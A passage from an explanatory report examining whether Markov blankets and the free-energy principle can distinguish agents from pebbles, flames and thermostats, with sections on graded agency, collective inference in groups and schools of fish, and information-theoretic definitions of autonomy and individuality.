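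Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from a beam that can move slightly. The beam's movement brings the pendulums into step, an effect associated with Christiaan Huygens. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket, and they say that the pendulums infer each other because the state of one can then be worked out from the state of the other. But the beam is probably not an exact blanket, because both pendulums push it, which makes its movement a collider.

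Flames are a borderline case, because Friston's 2013 account excluded them but Beck and Ramstead's does not.

If nearly everything is an agent, calling something an agent conveys almost no information. For example, if 999 of every 1,000 objects qualify, learning that a particular object does provides only 0.0014 bits. A broad concept can still be useful, though. Everything on a beach has mass, but objects with different masses respond differently to the same push. The problem with the second premise is that it doesn't identify anything that agents do differently.

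### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature conflates two meanings of "Markov blanket". One of them, the Pearl blanket, is a property of a model. Suppose that a third faulty copier extends the earlier chain, so that X passes to Y, Y to Z and Z to W. In a model with all four variables, the blanket of X is Y. If the model leaves out Y, the blanket of X is Z, even though the copiers haven't changed.

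A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary that separates an organism from its surroundings whether or not anyone models it. Bruineberg and colleagues say this confuses the map with the territory. They also distinguish two kinds of research. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a model to study a system, or asks what model a brain uses to interpret its surroundings. In "inference within a model", the scientist treats the organism itself as a model and the blanket as its literal edge.

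They conclude that neither kind of Markov blanket can settle philosophical questions by itself. Pearl blankets are well established, but they don't show where an organism ends or whether it has a mind. Friston blankets might, but only with extra metaphysical assumptions, and the answers then depend mostly on those assumptions. In the argument about pebbles, a Pearl blanket may be enough for the first premise, but the second requires more.

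In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston replies to Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind* and defends the language of inference. Kirchhoff, who had co-written the sentence about rudimentary agents, argues that the brain performs probabilistic inference only in an idealised description. Friston answers that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence, which can be exact at a suitable scale. An astronomer can describe the moon's movement exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Similarly, Friston says, we can describe the activity of large groups of neurons exactly as inference.

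This answers the charge that the description must be inaccurate, but it doesn't support the second premise. The moon follows the equations of motion exactly without calculating its orbit. Friston also says that the equivalence allows several interpretations, so the mathematics alone can't establish that the interpretation in terms of agency is correct.

*One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) offers more support for real boundaries. Ramstead argues that to be a thing at all is to be separable from everything else, which in classical physics means having some conditional independence from the environment. But this argument applies to any thing, including a pebble. Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". The state of someone's heart, for instance, is external relative to the brain states that track it, although the heart is inside the body.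 This usage is sensible, but it makes the choice of boundary depend on what one wants to explain. We can accept that an agent has several real boundaries, but we would still need some other reason to call what lies inside any of them an agent.

### The Markov blanket trick

Raja and colleagues (2021) made a related criticism in *The Markov blanket trick*. The "trick" is that once a modeller finds a Markov blanket in a system's steady state, the description in terms of inference becomes available automatically. Ramstead agrees with this account of the method but rejects the argument against it, which he paraphrases as follows:

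1. If the free-energy principle can describe a system, that system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some interesting systems don't have Markov blankets.
3. Therefore, the principle can't describe those systems.

Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but says its second premise is false. He cites Sakthivadivel's result on weak blankets as proof that essentially all systems with enough variables have Markov blankets "in the appropriate sense". The result proves less than this, as the example of the thousand copies of the weather, wall and thermometer showed.

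Raja and colleagues object that the principle applies to too few systems. Even if Ramstead's answer to them is right, it strengthens the pebble argument, which is that the principle applies to too many. If essentially every large system has a blanket, then having one is even weaker evidence of agency. A defender can avoid both objections by claiming that the principle describes nearly everything, without claiming that everything it describes is an agent.

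Raja and colleagues also say that the principle isn't special, because modellers could use other methods, such as maximum entropy. Ramstead replies that the two methods are equivalent, and that a free-energy model is therefore the best model of a system given what we know about it. Such a model can still be badly wrong. If all we know about a die is that its rolls average 3.5, the maximum-entropy model gives each face a probability of one sixth, but a die that lands only on 1 and 6, equally often, has the same average. The equivalence also means that a modeller could describe the system equally well without mentioning its beliefs, which was part of the original complaint.

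### Is the principle supposed to be testable?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the free-energy principle is unfalsifiable. Its defenders agree, but Byrnes argues that this makes the principle dispensable, because whatever follows from it also follows from the premises used to prove it.

The usual reply is that a principle, unlike a model, isn't meant to be tested. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. To calculate the path of a thrown ball, a physicist can look for the path where small changes barely alter a quantity called the action. The principle predicts nothing until the physicist specifies the forces on the ball. With gravity alone, the predicted path is a parabola. A real ball lands short of where the parabola ends because of air resistance, so the physicist corrects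 the forces and keeps the principle.

This is a good reply to the charge that an untestable principle must be useless. Researchers can specify what a particular brain predicts and prefers, derive its behaviour, and test the result. But the comparison with physics also counts against the second premise. The ball follows the path given by the principle of least action, yet nobody concludes that it compared the possible paths and chose one. If the free-energy principle is like that principle, obeying it isn't evidence of agency.

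Byrnes's point about derivation is harder to answer. It would apply to any theorem, yet theorems are useful because they save us from repeating their proofs. Whether the free-energy principle also saves work depends on the case, and it saved none in predicting the governor's movements.

### Are cells more like flames or pendulums?

The free-energy description may also leave out the most distinctive feature of organisms, which is that they continually break down and rebuild their own boundaries. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire cell membrane in about 4 to 10 minutes, and many cells replace their enzymes in much less time than the cells themselves live. A cell's membrane falls apart when the cell's activity stops for good, whereas the beam connecting Huygens's pendulums is still there after they stop and can carry movement between them again later. The philosopher Hans Jonas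 made a similar point against cybernetics in 1953, writing that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep going.

Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) criticises the free-energy principle. According to the publisher, the principle reduces self-preservation to the requirement that a living system keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Nave argues that this is inadequate for organisms, which MIT Learn's summary of the book (2026) describes as both complex and inherently unstable.

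Part of this criticism can be answered, because a blanket doesn't have to consist of the same matter throughout. Ramstead says that weak blankets allow material to be replaced and may help with things like candle flames, and Beck and Ramstead's moving labels let molecules enter and leave a boundary.

But moving labels can follow a flame as well as a cell, so they make the description apply to more things. They also don't show whether a part rebuilds its own boundary, just as the thick blankets in Pearson's simulation didn't distinguish a self-reproducing spot from an empty patch of the dish.

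### Typical states and good states

The philosophers Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, Mind, Agency*, argue that Markov blankets fail to pick out the boundaries that matter for evolution. They say we have to ask what the organism is for to find those boundaries, and we can't learn that from a statistical boundary. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, so they ask how reducing free energy contributes to either. They quote a 2012 paper in which Friston and others call adaptive fitness and negative free energy "the same thing", and see no reason to accept this.

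A system's typical states can be bad for it. Suppose that 90 per cent of the chicks in a population are underfed and 10 per cent are well fed. Being underfed then has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and being well fed 3.3 bits. If the steady state represents the chicks' preferences, they "prefer" to be hungry. A Pacific salmon presents a different problem, because it swims upriver, spawns and dies, which is excellent for its fitness but ends its steady state.

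Veit and Browning also raise the dark room problem. An animal that wanted only to avoid surprises could sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, but animals didn't evolve to do this. A defender can reply that an animal also expects to eat, so a room without food soon becomes surprising. This works as a model of behaviour only because the modeller includes the preference for food, as in the earlier example of planning.

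Kirchhoff and colleagues explain how such expectations might arise by imagining a creature that enters a river out of curiosity and drowns. After some generations of natural selection, its relatives keep away from the bank because they don't expect to find themselves in water. The story is plausible, but it depends on drowned animals leaving no more offspring. A pebble that rests on the bank for a thousand years also has a low probability of being in the water, though natural selection played no part in this. Selection, rather than the Markov blanket, therefore explains why the creature's expectations help it survive.

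### Do grades of agency solve the problem?

Defenders have responded to these objections by dividing things with Markov blankets into grades. This lets them distinguish a person from a pebble, but they concede that the difference isn't the Markov blanket. Whether this answers the objections to the free-energy account of agency depends on whether the conditions added to define the grades come from the theory itself, and on which things still meet them.

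Kirchhoff and colleagues were the first of these writers to make this division. They worried that a theory covering pendulums might be "explanatorily empty" about autonomy, so they distinguished mere active inference, which is all that pendulums do, from adaptive active inference. Organisms are adaptive because they can change how they interact with their surroundings. An adaptive pendulum could jump from beam to beam in search of one whose movements revealed the presence of another pendulum.

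One of their reasons for excluding pendulums doesn't work. They say that a pendulum's next state depends only on its present state, so it is "enslaved" by its here-and-now. But the theory starts from the Langevin equation with memoryless noise, and every system that this equation describes, including a person, has the same property. A person's past affects their future through traces it has left in their present state, such as memories.

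Their other condition is better. An adaptive system must have a generative model of how its future depends on its actions, and must use it to choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. This would exclude pendulums and pebbles. It is also a much stronger requirement than having a blanket, and behaviour in one situation may not show whether a creature meets it. An inherited reflex would keep an animal away from a river just as well as a prediction of drowning would. To tell them apart, we could build a bridge and see whether the animal crosses.

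Friston, Wiese and Hobson try to define a related grade, temporal depth, in terms of the system's own dynamics. They use the time τ that a system needs to return to its steady state after starting from some particular state. This critical time is reached when

D[q_τ(η, π) ‖ p(η, π)] ≈ 0

where π stands for the internal and blanket states together, q_τ for the predicted probabilities at time τ, and p for the steady-state probabilities. Systems with a short critical time respond by reflex, like a sea slug withdrawing its gill. Those with a long one, including people, look as if they are following long-term plans.

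However, the formula measures how long a system's starting state continues to affect it, and in passive objects this can be a very long time. If every spring in the row of beads were 100 times weaker, the beads would take 100 times as long to settle, but they wouldn't be planning any further ahead. A large boulder that has been in the sun may take a day to cool, while the sea slug's reflex is over within minutes.

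Friston, Wiese and Hobson acknowledge that even a thermostat has some temporal depth. They suggest that a better distinction might be between models that contain a single path into the future and models that compare several paths, each depending on what the system does. They also distinguish systems that only behave as if they computed with beliefs from systems for which describing them as computing helps explain what they do, and they put systems that represent the world in a third category. They don't say where the line between the first two categories falls, because that would require a theory of computation, but it is probably the most important line for deciding whether something is an agent.

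### Processes that keep each other going

Van Es and Kirchhoff are more explicit about bringing in a condition from outside. They first show that several ideas from the free-energy literature don't separate organisms from other things. Pebbles have active states too. A bacterium's internal states vary more than a pebble's, but the difference is only one of degree, and a large shingle beach might vary as much as the bacterium. Requiring a steady state away from equilibrium excludes the pebble, but some other non-living systems meet this condition, and organisms meet it only approximately. For example, a newly emerged butterfly is in a very different state from the caterpillar it used to be.

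They therefore turn to enactivism, which explains minds through the way living things maintain themselves. Enactivists call a system autonomous if it is operationally closed and precarious. It is operationally closed if each of its processes enables, and is enabled by, at least one of the others. It is precarious if the processes would stop without this support. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane allows control over what enters and leaves, and that exchange supplies the metabolism.

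The pebble fails the test because the processes involved don't form a loop. In Van Es and Kirchhoff's analysis, the river's flow moves the pebble, and both this movement and the hard objects in the river help wear down its surface, but the wearing down doesn't keep any of the other processes going.

A candle flame seems to meet van Es and Kirchhoff's general definition. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process enables the next, and all of them stop if one does. An enactivist could exclude the flame by also requiring the system to produce a membrane or to regulate its exchanges, as the cell does, but the general definition doesn't include that requirement.

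Van Es and Kirchhoff also find it difficult to translate their condition into free-energy terms. Enabling can run one way and must be helpful, whereas coupled processes influence each other and may do harm. Their best translation also implies that if one process in the network stops, its neighbours receive very surprising inputs and stop too, until the whole network collapses, though real organisms often have backups. They conclude that the principle can reproduce only a limited version of autonomy, so telling an organism from a pebble depends largely on the enactivist definition.

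### Strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and others define grades within the theory. They call any set of internal states together with its blanket a "particle", whatever its size, and distinguish kinds of particle, in three pairs. The conditions below use this report's notation, in which J_μa is the direct influence of the active states on the internal states.

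| Kind of particle | Condition | An example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | it has no active states | the thermometer in the one-way chain |
| Active | it has active states | the governor |
| Dissipative | noise noticeably affects its own motion | the beads in a liquid |
| Conservative | noise has almost no effect on its own motion | the moon |
| Ordinary | J_μa ≠ 0 | the row of four beads |
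| Strange | J_μa = 0 | a thermostat |

Strange particles matter most for agency. Their active states affect their internal states only indirectly, through the sensory states, so the internal states have to stand for beliefs about what the particle is doing as well as about what is outside it. Such a particle looks as if it infers its own actions, and Friston and his colleagues suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

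This condition improves on the claim that any blanket makes an agent. It concerns couplings, so an investigator can test it by changing the active states while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the internal states respond. It excludes the row of four beads because the active bead there pulls directly on the internal one.

But it doesn't exclude a thermostat. The room's temperature is the external state, the thermometer's reading is the sensory state, the switch is the internal state and the heater is the active state. The heater affects the switch only by warming the room and changing the reading, so J_μa is zero. The parts are also large enough that noise barely affects how they work. A thermostat therefore has the couplings of a strange particle, although it has only one response to a cold room.

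Friston, Wiese and Hobson suggest that a system must compare several possible actions to count as an agent. This requirement would exclude a simple thermostat, but the pattern of couplings doesn't show whether a system meets it. A chess computer and a thermostat could both have J_μa = 0, and an investigator would have to examine what happens inside them to find out which one compares possible actions.

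## Are the parts of an agent agents too, and are groups of agents?

Systems often contain smaller systems with their own boundaries. A person contains organs, the organs contain cells, and the person may belong to a family or a company. The free-energy principle describes all of them in the same way. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) say in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* that it can describe systems and their components at any scale, "from rocks to rockstars".

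### Blankets inside blankets

A modeller moves up a level by ignoring the internal states of many small parts and combining their blanket states into the states of a larger part. The larger part then has internal, external, sensory and active states of its own, and its equations have the same form as those of the small parts. *The inner screen model of consciousness* describes the brain as a hierarchy of such blankets, from parts of single neurons up to brain-wide networks.

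According to *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), any blanket changes slowly compared with the blankets one level down. A city's boundary, for example, doesn't change from hour to hour as people commute across the city.

Sparse links help create this difference in speed. In Simon's building example, heat passed 100 times as readily within rooms as between them, and temperature differences within a room disappeared about 50 times as fast as differences between rooms. If heat passed only ten times as readily within rooms, the ratio of speeds would fall to 5.5. If it passed equally readily everywhere, the ratio would be 1, and the rooms would no longer form a separate level. Friston and colleagues similarly say that a higher-level intelligence depends on sparse coupling and on how the network connects its parts.

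But the building has distinct levels without containing any agents. If having a blanket doesn't make a pebble an agent, nesting blankets inside other blankets doesn't produce an agent either.

### What a group would have to show

Some supporters of the principle make the stronger claim, described in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022), that a group of Bayesian agents necessarily forms a larger Bayesian agent. Bayesian agents revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* suggests, for instance, that each arm of a foraging ant colony might represent a hypothesis, such as "there is food here".

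To support the claim that a group of agents is itself an agent, a researcher has to show that the group has a blanket of its own, in addition to its members' blankets, and that some variable belonging to the group as a whole behaves as a belief about what is outside the group. The second condition needs separate evidence because all the members can have beliefs without the group having one.

Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, gives a formal test for the second condition. Let s be the detailed state of all the members and y the input from outside. F_y is the physical change that follows, C is a rule for reading the group's belief from the members' states, and B_y is a rule for revising that belief in light of y. The group variable behaves as a belief if

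C(F_y(s)) ≈ B_y(C(s))

Letting the members change and then reading the group's belief should give about the same result as reading the belief first and then revising it. C and B_y must stay the same across states and inputs. Otherwise, one could adjust them after the fact to make any description of Watt's governor fit.

Suppose two people estimate a temperature at 10 and 20 degrees, and we take their average, 15, as the group's belief. Both then see a thermometer that reads 30. If each moves 30 per cent of the way towards the reading, their estimates become 16 and 23, and the average becomes 19.5. Moving the average itself 30 per cent of the way also gives 19.5, so the group's belief changes by the same rule as each person's.

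Now suppose that one person moves 50 per cent of the way toward the reading and the other only 10 per cent. If the faster learner began at 10, the new average is 20.5. If the faster learner began at 20, it is 18.5. The old average and the reading are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those two numbers can give the right new average in both. The average is therefore not a belief of the group, although each person still has a belief.

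### Two searchers on a ring

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, set out to connect the free energy of individuals with that of a group. They simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knows where it is. At each step, each agent receives a one-bit chemical signal and sees how far away its partner is and how the partner last moved. It then moves one cell or stays put, whichever minimises its own free energy. The strong agent detects the signal with a probability of up to 0.99, and the weak agent with a probability of up to 0.05. Each agent has two equally desirable targets 15 cells apart, one shared with its partner and one private.

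The researchers varied two abilities. An agent with theory of mind works out its own position partly from its partner's movements, on the assumption that the partner is heading for its targets. Only the weak agent could have this ability, at a strength of 0.20 on a scale that runs to 0.99. Goal alignment removes both agents' private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times and scored the group by

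F_group = D[q ‖ p]

where q is the proportion of agents at each position and p is a model that expects them to be near the food.

| Version | Theory of mind (weak agent) | Goal alignment | Individual performance | Group free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | the strong agent is faster and more accurate | the baseline |
| 2 | 0.20 | no | the weak agent improves | no apparent improvement |
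| 3 | 0 | yes | the weak agent does worse than in version 2 | lower than in versions 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | yes | the weak agent clearly improves | the lowest |

In versions 1 and 2, the agents pursued shared and private targets about equally often. In one 200-step run of version 4, the strong agent had worked out its position by about step 50. The weak agent began to settle on the target only around step 150, when it could interpret its partner's movements. Kaufmann and colleagues plot the group's free energy as curves and call the results illustrative.

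Kaufmann and colleagues assume a group-level agent in their model and don't demonstrate one. The "group" is many copies of the pair, each in a separate environment, so the pairs never exchange anything. The researchers label the agents' positions as the group's internal states and the food sources as its sensory states. They add a global environment but don't define the group's actions or test whether this blanket makes the inside and outside independent.

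The score doesn't require a group either. In version 1 even the two partners don't interact, yet the formula still gives the "group" a free energy. Aligning the agents' goals lowers that free energy almost by construction, because an agent at its private target is 15 cells from the shared one. The researchers assigned the shared goals themselves, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the group's inference emerges without outside constraints or incentives. The simulation does show that an agent with poor senses can do better by watching a partner with good ones.

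### Groups with a belief of their own

Heins and colleagues found a case in which a group of agents does perform inference as a whole. Each agent displays "up" or "down" and sees only its neighbours' displays. It treats them as evidence about a hidden state, then chooses its own display at random according to its belief. If d is the number of neighbours showing "up" minus the number showing "down", then

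P(up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(ζ + γd)))

where γ is how reliable the agent takes its neighbours to be and ζ is its initial bias. When the agents update one at a time, the group's displays follow the probabilities of a Boltzmann machine, a kind of network that can perform Bayesian inference. If someone fixes the displays of a few agents to represent data, the others sample possible explanations of the data in proportion to their probability.

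However, Heins and colleagues designed the agents to produce this result, and they call the equivalence "very fragile". For example, two agents who see only each other, with γ = 1 and ζ = 0, agree 88 per cent of the time if they take turns updating, as the group's model requires. If they update simultaneously, each responds to what the other displayed one step earlier, and in the long run they agree only half the time. Neither agent's beliefs or rules have changed, but the group no longer samples from the same distribution.

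Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, worked in the other direction and estimated a group's model from its behaviour. The group played a game with three slot machines, which gave the usually preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member passed the outcomes on to between 4 and 100 internal members, who voted on which machine to play next, and another member acted on the votes. The researchers fitted a model to the group's observations and actions alone, as a psychologist might do for one person. They estimated the group's action precision, which is how reliably it chooses the option it considers best.

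When the members were identical and each machine's chance of selection equalled its share of the vote, the group was exactly as precise as its members. Precision rose much more steeply when the machine with the most votes always won. For example, if each member picks the best of three machines 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent, four members using this rule would pick the best machine 73 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. A hundred members would pick it almost every time. So the voting rule can make a group more decisive than any of its members.

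When members preferred different outcomes, their votes conflicted, so the group's estimated precision fell sharply. A divided group can therefore look like an erratic individual. The researchers also built the group's blanket by hand and acknowledge that a group need not have a suitable model of its surroundings.

The simulated fish in Heins's 2026 study have no beliefs as individuals. They represent golden shiners, which prefer dim water but can't individually tell in which direction it gets darker. Each fish just slows down where it is darker and follows its neighbours. But the difference in speed between two fish contains information about the darkness gradient, θ, along the line between them:

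v₁ − v₂ ≈ κ θ·(x₁ − x₂)

Here v and x are the speeds and positions of the fish, and κ is how strongly darkness affects speed. A third fish, off to one side, provides information about the other direction. Heins combined such differences across the school into a probability distribution for θ.

The estimated direction was typically about 14 degrees off in schools of 64 fish and about 57 degrees off in schools of 256, which spread over water where the gradient varied. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the accuracy to almost nothing, so the estimate depended on which fish was moving at which speed. The estimate was also overconfident in large schools. With 128 fish, the squared errors in local estimates averaged about three times what the distribution implied.

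This is better evidence of a group belief than the ring model provides, because the estimate is about something no fish can detect alone. The estimate also helps predict where the school goes next. By contrast, *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) gives each member a model of its neighbours and gets realistic group movement without needing a group belief. Heins still calculates the school's belief from outside, and says a direct test would have to identify physical quantities in the school that change as the belief should.

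Experiments on living tissue suggest that a group of cells can have a goal. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes experiments on the kidney tubules of newts, which normally have 8 to 10 cells around their circumference. When researchers made the cells larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells formed the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the channel. The cells reached the same shape by different means, which is hard to explain if each just repeats a fixed routine. Pezzulo and Levin argue that cells sharing electrical signals can store the pattern of a whole organ, a much larger goal than any one cell has. But by "goal" they mean a preferred state that a system moves towards, which a thermostat also has.

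### Parts that disagree

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that active inference treats an agent's parts as cooperating with each other, and the agent as strategic only towards other agents. This gives one level a special status. If the parts are agents too, they should also be able to compete, bargain and mislead each other.

Active inference usually combines conflicting predictions by giving more weight to more confident ones. If two parts predict 10 and 20 with equal confidence, the combined prediction is 15. If the first part instead reports four times as much confidence as the second, the result is 12. A part can therefore move the result toward its preferred value by exaggerating its confidence.

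Ngo sees a related problem in the standard theory of rational choice, which represents an agent's goals by a utility function. A theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that if a group of such agents also maximises utility, it must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, the group gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to who gets the cake and has no reason to prefer an even split. One reply is that, with these values, Alice and Bob should happily agree in advance to give all the cake to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply. Ngo answers that this would encourage them to lie about the costs, and that the loser would want to back out.

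He proposes instead that the parts bargain over a procedure in which each does best by being honest, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In his sketch, which he calls coalitional agency, parts bet on their predictions in a market and bid for the right to carry out their plans. They vote on questions of value, and one ballot drawn at random decides the result. The proportional voting in Waade and colleagues' group works like this random draw. In a single vote, a member gains nothing by misreporting its favourite, because its ballot counts only if it is drawn.

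Ngo hopes the market's prices would serve as the whole agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. Both would be variables of the group, as Heins's test requires. But Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative, and it doesn't yet specify a testable procedure.

### Influence between levels

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of people and AIs, uses the term hierarchical agency for agents made up of other agents. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he counts a system as an agent if a description in terms of beliefs and goals is short and efficient. His written dialogue *Hierarchical Agency* contrasts a corporation with a random crowd, which is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds than from beliefs and goals. His standard is more permissive than Heins's test, since such a description can be useful even if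 no variable in the group behaves as a belief.

Kulveit thinks that game theory deals well with agents at the same level, but that existing mathematics deals poorly with influence between levels. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, explains how members' preferences produce a collective decision. But the decision isn't an agent like the members, and the theory can't easily express a company's desire for more loyal employees.

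He gives a cult as an example of what can go wrong. Its members approve of what they are doing and share its goals, so comparing utility functions reveals no conflict. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. A family that works well, by contrast, makes its members more capable. Kulveit has a similar concern that a corporation that moves its thinking from people to AI could remain an agent while the people in it lose their influence.

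Markets allow influence in both directions between the traders and the market as a whole. But Kulveit considers them "not expressive enough", which is a problem for Ngo's proposal. A bid carries little information, and anything a trader can't express in one has no effect on the market. Even a few deals made outside the market would change how it behaves. Parts with little computing power might also lose out to the others, however important they were to the whole.

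Kulveit thinks the mathematics of active inference is a more promising starting point than the alternatives, and he is sympathetic to the search for a "physics of agency". But he wonders whether trying to explain everything with the free-energy principle is too bold. He thinks the narrower claim, that brains constantly predict their sensory inputs, is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists.

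## What further conditions would separate agents from other things with boundaries?

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system that, besides having a boundary, starts its own actions and is guided by goals or norms. Having goals or norms implies that some outcomes are better or worse for the system itself.

A Markov blanket doesn't meet even the requirement about the boundary. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires a system to define its own individuality. A cell does this by building its own membrane, whereas an observer can find a blanket around almost any set of variables. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the requirement about activity with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The ball supplies the energy for the wall's movement, whereas a bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement.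 The paper also lists a separate fourth condition, adaptivity, which means that the system adjusts what it does to pursue its goals.

None of these conditions comes with a way to measure it. Later proposals make individual conditions precise enough to test, usually by leaving out the others.

### Parts that keep themselves going

A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into stable behaviour. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, therefore consider stability too weak a sign of agency, and they criticise Barandiaran and colleagues' account for relying on it. They require organisational closure, which means that a system produces and maintains the constraints that make its own processes possible. A constraint is anything that channels a process, such as an enzyme or a membrane. A cell's enzymes wear out, but the reactions they speed up help to make new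 ones. A candle flame lacks this kind of closure because it keeps itself burning without replacing its wick.

Closure is still not enough for agency in their theory, which separates four conditions:

- Autonomy means that the system regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it.
- Goal-directedness means that its activity tends to keep it viable.
- Agency means that it anticipates, changing how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.
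- Open-endedness means that it can rebuild the very variables and norms that define its future viability.

To compare systems, López-Díaz and Gershenson draw a diagram of how a cell makes and assembles its components, then remove chosen relations and work out which abilities disappear. The result is a partial order rather than a single ranking, because two weakened systems may each lack something the other has. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Markov blankets only as modelling tools, because the blankets can't show which systems produce their own boundaries.

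A diagram can't show that a real system works as drawn, and López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that this takes experimental evidence. Closure must also be a matter of degree, because someone with a pacemaker depends on a constraint that their body doesn't regenerate, yet is no less an agent. A machine that never repaired itself would fail the first condition, however well it planned. Gardner and Baulin (2025) accept that consequence in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* They reserve the word "agential" for self-producing systems, arguably only organisms at present, and call AI systems that seem autonomous "agentic".

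Critch's definition of a living system in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* also requires self-maintenance, since the part's decisions must keep its boundary and its own way of deciding in existence. To test this, one measures how badly a decision rule r describes what the part does:

error(r) = D[p(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) ‖ r(V′, A′ | V, A, P)]

averaged over the states on the right of the bars. The rule fits if the error stays small over a whole period. Critch reasons that choices that wrecked the boundary would soon make the rule stop fitting, so a rule that goes on fitting must make sufficiently self-preserving choices.

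A rock also satisfies Critch's definition. The smallest error that any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration, the information that leaks past the boundary. Very little leaks into a rock, and one simple rule can describe it for centuries. Its "decisions" preserve the boundary only in the sense that they don't break it. We could exclude the rock by asking what would have happened under a different rule. A cell's membrane would fail if the cell stopped repairing it, whereas a rock does nothing to maintain its boundary. Critch doesn't present the definition as a test of agency, and avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often "not very agentic".

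### Information a part needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, build a comparison of this kind into their definition. They divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a period τ and a probability distribution for the starting states. They measure the system's viability by how narrow its range of states is at the end:

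V = −H(X_τ)

Next they imagine scrambling the correlations between system and environment while leaving the probabilities for each side unchanged. The value of the information is the viability that this destroys:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A rock moved to another field would be about as likely to be intact a year later as one left where it was. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air would also carry on much as before. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter would probably starve if it were moved to a different forest.

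Suppose the bird's food is in one of four trees, and its memory records which one (2 bits) and the colour of a distant flower (1 bit). If the bird finds the food, it ends the year in one particular living state. If it doesn't, its remains end up in any of 1,024 equally likely states. When its memory is intact, the bird always finds the food, so its final entropy is zero. When the memory is scrambled, the bird picks the right tree one time in four, and the entropy rises to 0.81 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.3 bits. This increase is the value of the information. Scrambling only the flower's colour leaves the entropy at zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the smallest amount of information that preserves full viability the semantic information, which in this example is 2 of the 3 bits.

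Unlike the bird, which stored its information before the start, a bacterium that swims towards food gathers information as it goes. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead scramble the flow of information from the environment, which they measure as transfer entropy. A mutant that sensed food and swam away from it would have information of negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

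*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the test to simulated foragers, measuring viability by lifetime. Making the foragers' sensors less accurate barely changed their lifetimes at first, which means that much of their information about their surroundings did not help them survive. Below a threshold, their lifetimes fell steadily as more information was lost.

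The definition has some awkward results. A bird that always froze solid in the same position would have lower entropy, and so higher "viability", than a healthy one that might be anywhere in the forest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures of viability, but someone then has to choose one. Agents also care about things other than survival. A person who runs into a burning house to save a child may act on accurate information and die as a result. By this measure the information has negative value, as it does for the mutant bacterium.

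Even rocks can have semantic information under a suitable starting distribution. Suppose that half of all rocks are soft, that half of all places are exposed to the weather, and that a soft rock in an exposed place crumbles into one of 1,024 states. If every soft rock starts in a sheltered place, none crumble. Scrambling the rocks' locations would expose half the soft rocks and raise the entropy from 1 bit to 4. The correlation between rock type and location therefore keeps the entropy 3 bits lower, although the rocks don't use it. The version based on transfer entropy avoids this result because the sheltered rocks take in no information.

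### Carrying information into the future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, concentrate on individuality. They want a method that visitors to another planet could use to pick out its individuals without knowing what life there looks like. An individual, they propose, is something that carries information from its past into its future. With S for the system, E for its environment and a prime for the next step, they define three quantities:

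- organismal individuality, A* = I(S′;S)
- colonial individuality, A = I(S′;S|E)
- environmental determination, nC = I(S′;E|S)

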